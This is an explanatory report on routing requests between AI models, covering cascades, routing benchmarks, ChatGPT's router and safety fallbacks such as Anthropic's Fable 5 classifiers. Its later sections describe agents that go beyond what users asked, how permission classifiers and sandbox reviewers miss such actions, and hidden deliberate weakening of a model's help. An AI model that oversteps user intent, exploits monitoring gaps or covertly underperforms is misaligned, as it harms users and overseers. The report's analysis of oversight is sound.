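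A cascade pays for the weak model's answer even when it discards that answer and escalates the request to the strong model. If the weak model costs 1 unit per request and the strong model costs 10, a router that sends a share r of requests to the strong model costs an average of 1 + 9r per request, and a cascade that escalates a share s costs 1 + 10s. The cascade is therefore cheaper if it matches the router's accuracy while escalating less than nine-tenths as many requests, for example under 36% when the router sends 40% to the strong model. This is plausible when mistakes are easy to spot, as with a program that fails its tests, but less likely when wrong answers look as good as right ones.

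A router is better than a cascade when the models' prices are close. If the cheap model cost 5 instead of 1, the router would cost 7 and the cascade 9. A router is also better when most requests are hard, since at the original prices a cascade that escalates more than 90% of requests costs more than using the strong model for everything. A router can also shorten the wait. If the cheap model takes 2 seconds and the strong one 10, a request that the cascade escalates takes at least 12 seconds. The cascade also cannot show the cheap model's answer as it is generated, because it may have to withdraw it.

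### Signals for the decision

A cascade can judge the cheap model's answer by the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens (words or parts of words). A low average probability suggests that the model was unsure. This method takes almost no extra computation, but it measures how likely the wording was, so a correct answer in unusual words may score badly and a common misconception may score well. These probabilities are also unavailable for some commercial models.

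Repeated sampling means putting the same question to the cheap model several times and checking whether the answers agree. This is less sensitive to wording, but the model can make the same mistake every time. A judge model rates the answer instead. It may catch a reasoning error, but the study by Kim and colleagues found that models overrate answers containing mistakes they would make themselves.

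These checks also cost money, and a cascade runs them on every request. The table shows how many requests a cascade could escalate and still cost less than the router above, which costs 4.6 per request. It assumes that each extra sample and each reading by the judge costs as much as one cheap answer.

| Signal | Cost before any escalation | Share it can escalate for under 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | 36% |
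| Judge model | 2 | 26% |
| Three samples | 3 | 16% |
| Five samples | 5 | None |

With five samples, the cascade spends more than the router before it escalates any request. Repeated sampling makes sense only when the strong model costs far more than ten times as much as the cheap one, or when the cheap model runs on the user's own device, so extra answers cost almost nothing.

A router can instead use past results on similar requests. *VDAR-Router* (2026) describes the standard method, k-nearest neighbours, which finds the k stored requests whose embeddings are closest to the new one and averages each model's results on them. If the cheap model was right on six of the ten nearest requests and the strong model on nine, the estimated gain from using the strong model is 0.3. With only ten requests, this estimate could easily be off by 0.2. The method also fails when a small change of wording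 makes a question much harder, because the two versions have nearly the same embedding. To address this, *VDAR-Router* compares written analyses of what makes each request difficult.

Looking up past results makes it easy to replace a model. The operator runs the new model on the stored requests and adds its scores, without retraining anything. By contrast, Moslem and Kelleher note that EmbedLLM, which learns a numerical description of each model, needs retraining whenever a model joins the pool.

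Some methods use a model's internal representations as it reads the request, before it writes an answer. RouteLMT, a router for machine translation, uses the small translator's internal representation of the text to predict how much better the large model's translation would be. This requires less computation than a full cascade and uses more information about the small model than the text alone provides. However, it requires access to the small model's internals, which companies that sell access to closed models generally do not provide.

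Any of these scores can be poorly calibrated and still work with a threshold set on past requests, as long as it ranks requests in roughly the right order.

### Routing on disagreement

Most cascades ask whether the cheap answer is wrong. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, argue that they should ask how much the strong model would improve on it. If q is the probability that the cheap answer is right and t is the probability that the strong model's answer would be, the best rule is to escalate when

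t − q > τ,

where the threshold τ depends on the budget for the strong model. For a single cheap answer, this is the rule that Mozannar and Sontag derived for deferring to a person. If the cheap model has several attempts, the cascade should compare t with the attempt most likely to be right, and return that attempt if it does not escalate.

A cascade that escalates requests based only on whether the weak model's answer seems wrong may escalate some that the strong model would also get wrong. Similarly, an arbiter that uses only a model's confidence may give a person cases that are hard for both the person and the model.

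Estimating t and q normally requires a set of past answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Such marks are hard to get when a model controls a robot or a computer, because an action may look sensible and cause a problem several steps later. Noorani and colleagues replace them with a score based on how often the models disagree:

score = chance that the strong model disagrees with the cheap answer − chance that two answers from the strong model disagree with each other.

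The subtraction matters because when the strong model is unsure, a different answer from it is less likely to be a correction. Here are three invented requests.

| Strong model's answers | Cheap model's answer | Disagreement with cheap answer | Strong model's self-disagreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 80% of the time, B 20% | B | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Five different answers, 20% each | One of the five | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
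| A 80% of the time, B 20% | A | 0.20 | 0.32 | −0.12 |

The strong model is equally likely to disagree with the cheap model's answer in the first two rows, but only the first request is worth escalating. In the last row, escalating would probably make the result worse, because the cheap model has already given the strong model's most likely answer, and the strong model might produce B instead.

Noorani and colleagues collect several answers from each model to a set of training prompts and use them to train a predictor of disagreement. In use, the predictor needs only the request and the cheap model's output. Measuring disagreement directly would require calling the strong model on every request, which routing is meant to avoid.

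To compare the signals themselves, the researchers used heavy sampling to estimate the true probabilities on three benchmarks. When the strong model could take at most 40% of requests, routing on disagreement between the models worked better than even routing on the true probability that the weaker model's answer was wrong. Subtracting the strong model's self-disagreement improved the results at every limit. The trained predictors also outperformed other methods that need no marked answers, on both single questions and multi-step tasks.

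The score uses the strong model's answers as a stand-in for the truth, so it is most accurate when the strong model is very good. When both models make the same mistake, the cascade keeps the cheap model's answer, which does no harm. But when the cheap model is right and the strong model is confidently wrong, the score favours the strong model. The method is therefore well suited to saving money but not to finding such cases.

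### Combining a router and a cascade

An arbiter can send obviously hard requests straight to the strong model and use a cascade for the rest. Suppose 20% of requests go straight to the strong model, and another 20% go there after the cheap model has tried. At the earlier prices, the average cost is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.8, halfway between the router and the cascade. This is worthwhile if the cheap model's answers reveal enough mistakes that the arbiter could not predict from the request alone.

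Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) generalised this idea to any number of models. After each answer, their arbiter either stops or calls whichever model looks most useful next, so it can skip models or change their order. It relies on estimates of how good the current answer is and how good the next one would be.

Huang and colleagues point out that better estimates do not always lead to better choices. Suppose continuing is worth 0.10 and stopping is worth 0. One estimator gives values of −0.10 and 0, and another gives 0.25 and 0.15. The first has the smaller squared error (0.040 against 0.045) but leads to the wrong choice, stopping, while the second leads to the right one. Their system, RLCascadeRouter, therefore learns the choice directly by trial and error. It bases each choice on the request, the latest answer, the models already used and the money spent. Its reward is the change in a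 weighted sum of answer quality and cost.

Huang and colleagues report that RLCascadeRouter outperformed strong baselines on ten benchmarks with 13 models, and could use new models without retraining. With only two models, there are few orders in which to call them, so most of the benefit would have to come from better decisions about when to stop.

BEST-Route, another combined method that Moslem and Kelleher describe, chooses whether to use a large model and how many answers to take from a small one. It estimates how difficult the request is, and a reward model picks the best of the small model's answers. The user sets a threshold that trades quality against cost.

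### Learned routers and simple baselines

*LLMRouterBench* (2026) collected more than 400,000 results from 33 models on 21 datasets and compared ten routing methods on the same questions. Most performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the benchmark's average scores when cost does not matter.

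| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 48.8 |
| RouterDC | 61.3 |
| Best single model | 68.0 |
| GraphRouter | 70.3 |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2 |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.9 |
| Avengers | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1 |
| Perfect arbiter | 91.6 |

RouterDC did much better than chance but worse than sending every request to the best single model, so it failed the break-even test. The best router scored about four points higher than the best single model, or a sixth of what a perfect arbiter would gain. Choosing one model for each dataset would have gained five points. This suggests that the routers mostly learned which model suits each kind of question, and learned little about which individual questions a model would get wrong.

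The perfect arbiter's score overstates what any router could achieve, because it includes lucky guesses. If 33 models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would almost certainly be right, and the perfect arbiter would pick it, which no router could learn to do. With two models, the chance that at least one guesses right is still 44%. Running each model several times on each question and counting how often it is right would give a better estimate of the possible gain.

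*LLMRouterBench* found that the models had strongly complementary abilities and that routers often failed to pick a model that could answer the question. Adding many more models or changing the embedding helped little.

More elaborate training has not solved the problem. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared nearest-neighbour lookup with 11 trained routers on five benchmarks. Lookup was among the best methods on every benchmark and about as good as the typical trained router on hard questions. On concordance, which measures how well a method ranks the models on each question, the trained routers improved on lookup by at most 0.006. *LLM Router* (2026), which studies routing on a model's internal activations, tried several more complicated designs, including graph networks and labels from a judge model. None gave an improvement distinguishable from noise.

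These results make nearest-neighbour lookup the sensible starting point. A designer who wants something more complicated should first show that it beats lookup on the service's own requests. Testing 20 routers and reporting the best score will overstate the winner's performance, since some of its lead is luck, so the final comparison needs questions that weren't used to choose it.

The results for cost are similar. The table shows some of Huang and colleagues' results from the part of *LLMRouterBench* that counts both score and cost.

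| Method | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone | 54.7 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5 alone | 65.1 | 124.8 |
| Random choice among 13 models | 51.8 | 50.2 |
| HybridLLM | 65.1 | 125.0 |
| FrugalGPT | 66.4 | 124.3 |
| GraphRouter | 66.4 | 125.9 |

HybridLLM scored exactly the same as GPT-5 on all ten benchmarks, which suggests that it sent every request to GPT-5. FrugalGPT and GraphRouter scored slightly higher than GPT-5 but saved almost nothing. Other settings might have saved more but reduced accuracy.

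GPT-5 had the best average but scored only 16% on one software engineering test, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36%. Using the best single model for each benchmark would have averaged 69.1, more than any of these three routers. An operator who knows that requests come from a few distinct tasks could get much of that benefit without a router by always sending each task to the same model.

### ChatGPT's router

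The most widely used router so far was the one OpenAI launched with GPT-5 in August 2025. ChatGPT users had previously picked a model from a menu that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). GPT-5 combined fast models with slower ones that reasoned at length before answering, and the router chose between them for each request.

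GPT-5's router was out of action for part of its first day, so the model "seemed way dumber", Altman said in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). OpenAI changed the router's decision boundary and promised to show more clearly which model was answering. Many users also resented losing older models they liked and control over which model they used. Within days, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users and added a choice of Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

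The failure was only part of the reason for the backlash. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were upset mainly because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4. But because the router was hidden, users who got a poor answer could not tell whether the strong model had failed or had never received the question.

Once it worked, the router increased the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Altman gave these figures shortly after launch, and they appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Routers usually aim to save money by sending fewer requests to an expensive model, but this one probably raised OpenAI's costs because most ChatGPT users had rarely chosen a reasoning model themselves.

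In December 2025, four months after the launch, OpenAI withdrew automatic switching for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users now got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking. In a release note, a copy of which Devicebase published, OpenAI said it made the change to maximise choice, and it told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat experience. However, a source familiar with the matter told the magazine that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer.

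These explanations are compatible. A router that considers only answer quality will choose a slow model whenever it is slightly better, even if the user would rather have a quick answer. The routing rule should therefore count waiting time against a model, just as a deferral rule counts the person's time against deferring to them. OpenAI has not published figures on how often the router picked the better model, so the router's withdrawal shows that it did not suit many users, but not that its choices were inaccurate.

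Paying users kept the router for longer. By March 2026, it was an option in a "Configure" menu, The Decoder reports. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers as well on 14 September 2026, though ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons.

By late October 2026, paying ChatGPT users set the amount of thinking with a slider, while Free and Go users could select "Think" for harder questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes one remaining automatic option, a ChatGPT Business setting that lets the service use extra thinking when the user has selected Instant. ChatGPT may also switch models when a user reaches a usage limit, regardless of the question.

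### Routers for developers

While OpenAI was removing its router from ChatGPT, other companies were selling routers to software developers. These developers pay for each request, so they have a direct reason to accept a slightly worse answer for a lower price. They can also test a router on their own work before adopting it.

In September 2026, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare announced a router that balances expected quality against price (*Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router*, 2026). A classifier scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that in Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost.

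Over 100 tasks, that means ten more failures but saves the price of about 67 tasks on Opus. The router is therefore worthwhile if a failure costs less than 6.7 times the price of a task on Opus. If Opus costs 50 cents per task, the limit is about $3.30. A failure may well cost less than that in an automated job that can cheaply detect it and try again. It probably costs more if a programmer needs ten minutes to find and fix it.

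Cloudflare's *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026) attributes the reduced cost of the company's AI code reviewer to both routing and prompt caching, which reuses the processing of text that a model has already read. The 68% is therefore not an estimate of the savings from routing alone.

Microsoft's router chooses from more than 40 models. According to *Model router in Foundry Models*, published in November 2026, it first removes models that cannot handle the request, for example because they do not accept images. It then estimates how well each remaining model would answer and picks one based on whether the customer wants to favour quality, low cost or a balance of the two. Every response names the model that produced it, so developers can trace a bad answer to a particular routing choice, which ChatGPT users found hard to do at first.

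LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to many companies' models, compared two routers in its *Auto Routing Benchmark*, one of the more informative commercial tests. Both routers chose among three Gemini models at different prices. One scored each request's complexity with fixed rules, and the other, a semantic router, went by the request's meaning. The control assigned requests at random while spending the same amount. At savings of about 58%, the semantic router got 82 of 90 exact-answer questions right and the rule-based one got 71. Only the semantic router did significantly better than the control.

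The failure of the rule-based router is a warning against judging a request's difficulty by its length or vocabulary. A cheap model may easily handle a long request with technical words but fail on a short riddle. Without the shuffle, a 58% saving might have made both routers look successful.

In another test, LiteLLM compared its router with sending everything to Claude Opus 5. On 220 prompts from six public benchmarks, the router cost 40.4% less and passed 91.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for Opus 5, a difference of about six prompts. On a set of 8,399 questions, it cost 74.5% less but kept only 87.3% of the quality. LiteLLM is reporting on a product it sells, and the router's mix of models evidently varies a great deal with the questions, so customers can't assume that either result will carry over to their own requests.

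### Routing within a long agent session

An AI agent may call a model dozens of times during one task, and many of those calls are routine. Sending the routine ones to a cheap model could save money, but a router that treats each call as a separate request can make bad choices.

A router often can't tell from the latest message alone how hard the next step is. "Yes, do that" could approve a spelling correction or the rewriting of a database. Lo reports in *Auto Router v1.97* that LiteLLM's classifier classified only 14% of follow-up messages correctly without the earlier conversation. Giving it the previous three turns raised this to 78%, at a cost of at most 61 cents per 1,000 requests. Three turns may still leave out an instruction from an hour before, such as a warning that the agent is working on a live system. InfoQ reports that practitioners had similar doubts about whether Cloudflare's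 router could track the stakes through a long session.

The conversation may also be too long for the cheap model. *Auto-Router* (Lo) gives the example of a simple question asked 300,000 tokens into a coding session. A small model could answer the question but cannot take in that much text. The router therefore has to check that the whole request fits in the model's context window before it assesses the question's difficulty.

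Changing models mid-session also adds cost because of prompt caching. Each step of a session normally resends the whole conversation, and a model that has recently processed the earlier part can reuse that work at a discount. A new model has to process everything from the start.

Switching from a strong model to a cheap one mid-conversation is worthwhile only if the cheap model can handle several steps in a row. Suppose reading the conversation costs 10 on the strong model and 1 on the cheap one, and cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. Reading for the next step then costs 1 on either model, because only the strong model has the conversation cached. A switch for one step therefore saves money only on output, and returning to the strong model costs 10 if its cache has expired. Over ten steps, reading costs 1.9 in total on the cheap model and 10 on the strong one.

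Microsoft has added a feature to its router that checks, at each step, whether the current model's cache is probably still available and whether that model's expected quality is close to that of the alternatives. If both are true, the router may keep the same model. The decision therefore depends on which agent acted last, as in the switching model that Balazadeh and colleagues developed for cars.

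Even if switching between models is free, choosing the best model for each step might not give the best result for the whole task. In the chess experiment by Shoresh and Loewenstein, a strong engine picked moves that the weaker players could not follow up. Similarly, a strong coding model might begin an ambitious redesign that a cheap model then has to finish. Routing on predicted disagreement can flag a step where the two models would act differently, but it doesn't measure how much the difference will matter 20 steps later. For now, it is probably safer to choose a model for a whole subtask, such as writing the tests, and reconsider the choice when the subtask ends or something goes wrong.

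## Passing risky requests to another model or to a person

A safety arbiter may take a request away from the strongest model because a good answer could help someone do harm, whereas routing by difficulty sends that model the hardest requests. A classifier, usually a smaller AI system, checks the exchange for signs of danger. If it finds any, the request goes to a more restricted model, which answers instead, or to a person, who decides whether to go ahead.

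Horvitz's threshold for software that acts unprompted works here too. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm that switching prevents if it is, and F the cost of switching if it isn't. Switching is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + H).

If preventing one harmful answer is worth 99 needless switches, the arbiter should switch whenever the chance of harm is above 1%, which includes many requests that are almost certainly innocent. A good fallback model lowers F, because innocent users still get an answer. But H is only the difference between how much the two models would help a criminal, so it is zero if the fallback would help just as much.

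### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service has 10,000 sessions, of which 1% are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones. It flags 95 harmful sessions and 396 harmless ones, or 4.9% of the total. Only about one in five flagged sessions is harmful, because harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1.

The table adds a lenient and a strict setting for the same classifier, also with invented numbers.

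| Setting | Harmful sessions caught, of 100 | Harmless sessions flagged, of 9,900 | Share of all sessions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 99 | 1.8% | 45% |
| Middle | 95 | 396 | 4.9% | 19% |
| Strict | 99 | 990 | 10.9% | 9% |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one adds about 20 false alarms for each extra harmful session caught, and moving from the middle setting to the strict one adds about 149. Whether either step is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is, so a company worried about biological weapons might accept a setting that would be unreasonable for spam.

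The share of harmful sessions matters as much as the setting. If that share were one in 1,000 instead of one in 100, only one flag in 43 would be correct at the middle setting. Longer sessions also produce more false alarms. If its errors are independent, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless requests will interrupt about 4% of harmless sessions with 20 requests and 18% of those with 100.

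### Claude Fable 5

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for three topics: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's outputs to train a competing one. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and users saw a notice. Anthropic said that the classifiers affected under 5% of sessions on average and that it had tuned them to be cautious. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, whatever their purpose.

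The 5% figure is the share of sessions that fell back, not an error rate. But if 5% of sessions fell back and no more than 1% were harmful, at least four in five fallbacks were false alarms, even if the classifier caught every harmful session.

People quickly complained about the safeguards. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that nearly every session in the coding tool Claude Code fell back at the first turn, including one where the only message was "hello!" (The Executive Brief, *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*).

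Fable 5 also had limits that users could not see. On requests about developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure, it would still answer but give weaker help. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's disclosure of this in its safety documentation. The methods included altering the prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic did not want to speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. It estimated that the limits would affect 0.03% of traffic.

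Goldman reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called this "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic itself would still use its best model for the same research. Anthropic apologised within about a day and made the safeguards visible. Nathan Lambert, the researcher who writes Interconnects, welcomed the quick change but thought it had not fully restored trust.

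Users who got a weak answer could not tell why, as with ChatGPT's hidden router, so most false alarms would have gone unreported. Even 0.03% of all traffic could include a large share of the work of someone who trains models for a living.

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported getting it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone and brought it back on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

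In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. For requests like these, H is close to zero. Anthropic blocks many of them anyway to create what it calls a safety margin. If the classifier is set to block many harmless requests too, a request that narrowly gets past it is unlikely to be dangerous. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

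Moving the boundary always trades one kind of error for the other, but a better classifier can reduce both. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. If the invented service above cut its false alarms by 85% and still caught 95% of harmful sessions, about three in five flags would be correct. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research but gave no miss rate, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from distinguishing requests better and how much from a looser boundary.

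Anthropic defends the broad blocking at launch by saying that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. This was reasonable for programmers, who got a stronger model sooner. Biologists benefited little, and requests for professional biology research still fall back to another model.

### Current practice at Anthropic

By September 2026, Anthropic had extended fallbacks to other models. The table draws on Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

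| Flagged topic | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Some work on developing frontier language models | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Distillation | An Opus model may answer | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

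The user sees a notice explaining each switch and a label on the answer showing which model wrote it. The conversation stays with the fallback model until the user switches back, like a latch in a Simplex system. Switching back may set off the classifier again, because the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also scan files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch.

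If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can reword the request or send it to a weaker model. Developers who use the models through Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

Anthropic also runs verification programmes that give approved security and life-science organisations looser safeguards. These address the base-rate problem. If vetting lowers the share of harmful sessions in a group from one in 100 to one in 1,000, a flag on a member of that group is much more likely to be a mistake, so looser safeguards make sense.

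### The effect on benchmark scores

Fallbacks make it hard for outsiders to measure a model, because another model may have written some of its answers. Testers had to either count the fallback's answers or mark blocked questions as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports the results when the testing company Vals AI tried both methods on Fable 5.

| Benchmark | With Opus 4.8 answering blocked questions | With blocked questions counted as failures |
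|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, a composite of tests | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The gap implies that the classifiers blocked at least 38% of the questions. These are exam questions, so nearly all the blocks were presumably false alarms, even if the questions fell within the topics Anthropic meant to cover. The composite score hardly changed, so an average over many kinds of work is a poor guide to what a scientist will experience.

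Another tester, Artificial Analysis, counted the fallback's answers, which it received on about 8% of the tasks in its index, and still ranked Fable 5 first. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 took over. Its combined score was 22.0%, behind GPT-5.5's 24.0%. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

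The blended score is the better guide for a customer who uses the fallback, as long as the customer's questions resemble those in the test. A researcher who wants to know what the stronger model can do needs the results for the tasks it handled alone, but those results leave out whole subjects.

### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI's safety router protects the user more than it protects other people. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon pass some conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI had found in tests that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently, so the fallback was meant to be more careful rather than less capable.

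Users noticed the switching later that month, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder pointed out was much broader than acute distress. The router evaluated each message separately and switched models only temporarily. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

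Many of the objections came from paying customers who had chosen GPT-4o. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should be able to choose a model that suits their tolerance for risk. On OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* requests a way to lock a chat to one model, because the switches were disrupting ongoing projects.

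Turley's reply doesn't fully answer them, since people won't think to ask about a switch unless they already suspect one. A prominent warning could make someone in distress feel judged, which might be a reason to be discreet. But users could learn of the switch from a small label naming the model, like the one on Claude's answers, which wouldn't draw much attention to the reason.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) reported that many of these conversations now went to GPT-5 Instant instead, which answers faster. The router made this switch if the user had selected Auto or a model that does not reason at length. Long waits had also made OpenAI's difficulty router unpopular, and someone in a crisis has more reason than most to want a prompt reply.

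Switching message by message keeps the interruption short, but the danger may come from a combination of messages. A question about medicine doses looks routine unless the same person talked about suicide an hour earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training the default model to connect such signs. A separate model also writes short "safety summaries" that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to another for a limited time.

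In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Without the starting rates, it is hard to know how many unsafe responses remain. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

The May announcement does not mention routing, and a default model that handles these conversations well would need a fallback less. According to OpenAI's release notes from September 2026, ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons. None of these statements gives the share of messages that the router switches or the share it switches by mistake.

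OpenAI has tried a different approach for cybersecurity and biology. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), in April 2026 its coding agent Codex sent requests flagged for cybersecurity to the less capable GPT-5.2 and displayed a notice. Vaughan also found dozens of false alarms reported by users. With GPT-5.6, a flag instead starts a further automated check while the user waits. The user may choose to retry with a weaker model, but OpenAI says this control will never switch models without telling the user.

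Many flagged requests from one account in a short period can trigger temporary extra checks on everything that account sends. A user's history is useful evidence, but a security researcher doing honest work will also be flagged repeatedly, so the same people may face most of the false alarms.

### Permission checks in coding agents

A coding agent can delete files, publish private data or change a live system. The usual safeguard is to ask the user before each risky action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. A later count found that they approved 97%.

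A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If 97% of the proposed actions are fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives better evidence. During a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt in which the researchers had replaced the command with a clearly dangerous one. The researchers also gave the same commands to Anthropic's permission classifier. The published totals imply these results:

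| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. An arbiter choosing between the two verdicts would have to be right in more than 99% of the cases where they disagreed to beat the classifier alone, and even a perfect arbiter would catch only six more commands. The test had real weaknesses, since the testers were not working on their own code and so had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was testing its own product. These weaknesses are unlikely to account for a gap this large.

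The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that designers should therefore treat a person's attention as limited. Someone who would review five requests carefully may review none carefully when there are hundreds. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

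People also turn off prompts that annoy them, as an F-16 pilot might switch off a system that pulled the plane up needlessly. In June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set rules that in practice let the agent run almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. Reading files and editing project files need no check. For other actions, a fast filter flags those that might be dangerous, and a slower check reviews them using written reasoning. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

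Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The last two columns below assume that ten in every 10,000 checked actions are dangerous.

| | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Blocks per 10,000 actions | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% | About 860 | 1% |
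| Filter and slower check | 17% | 0.4% | About 48 | 17% |

On that assumption, the slower check removes about 800 false alarms and lets through one more dangerous action. With only 52 test cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwriting its history.

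A false alarm does little harm here because the agent receives the classifier's reason for blocking the action and can try a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user. The user is still the final fallback but answers far fewer questions.

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex uses a second agent to review any action that would leave the sandbox, a restricted area where the coding agent works freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven rejections, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times. The reviewer caught 90.3% of invented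 test cases in which an agent went too far.

Results can be far worse when instructions are vague. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises AmPermBench, a test in which researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as clearing out old branches or cancelling a job. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. These figures cover every action, including any file edits that skip the classifier. More than half of the actions went too far, which would be extraordinary in normal use, so the 81% is not an estimate of everyday performance.

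Checks at a boundary also miss what happens inside it. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than asked while staying within their permissions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that actions inside the sandbox never reach their reviewer, and that it cannot guarantee security.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents for often offering only a choice between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer that users can barely control. User-written rules are a possible middle course, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares them with both options. However, a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation. For instance, a rule that lets an agent delete files in a temporary folder could destroy a user's results if they later keep the only copy there.

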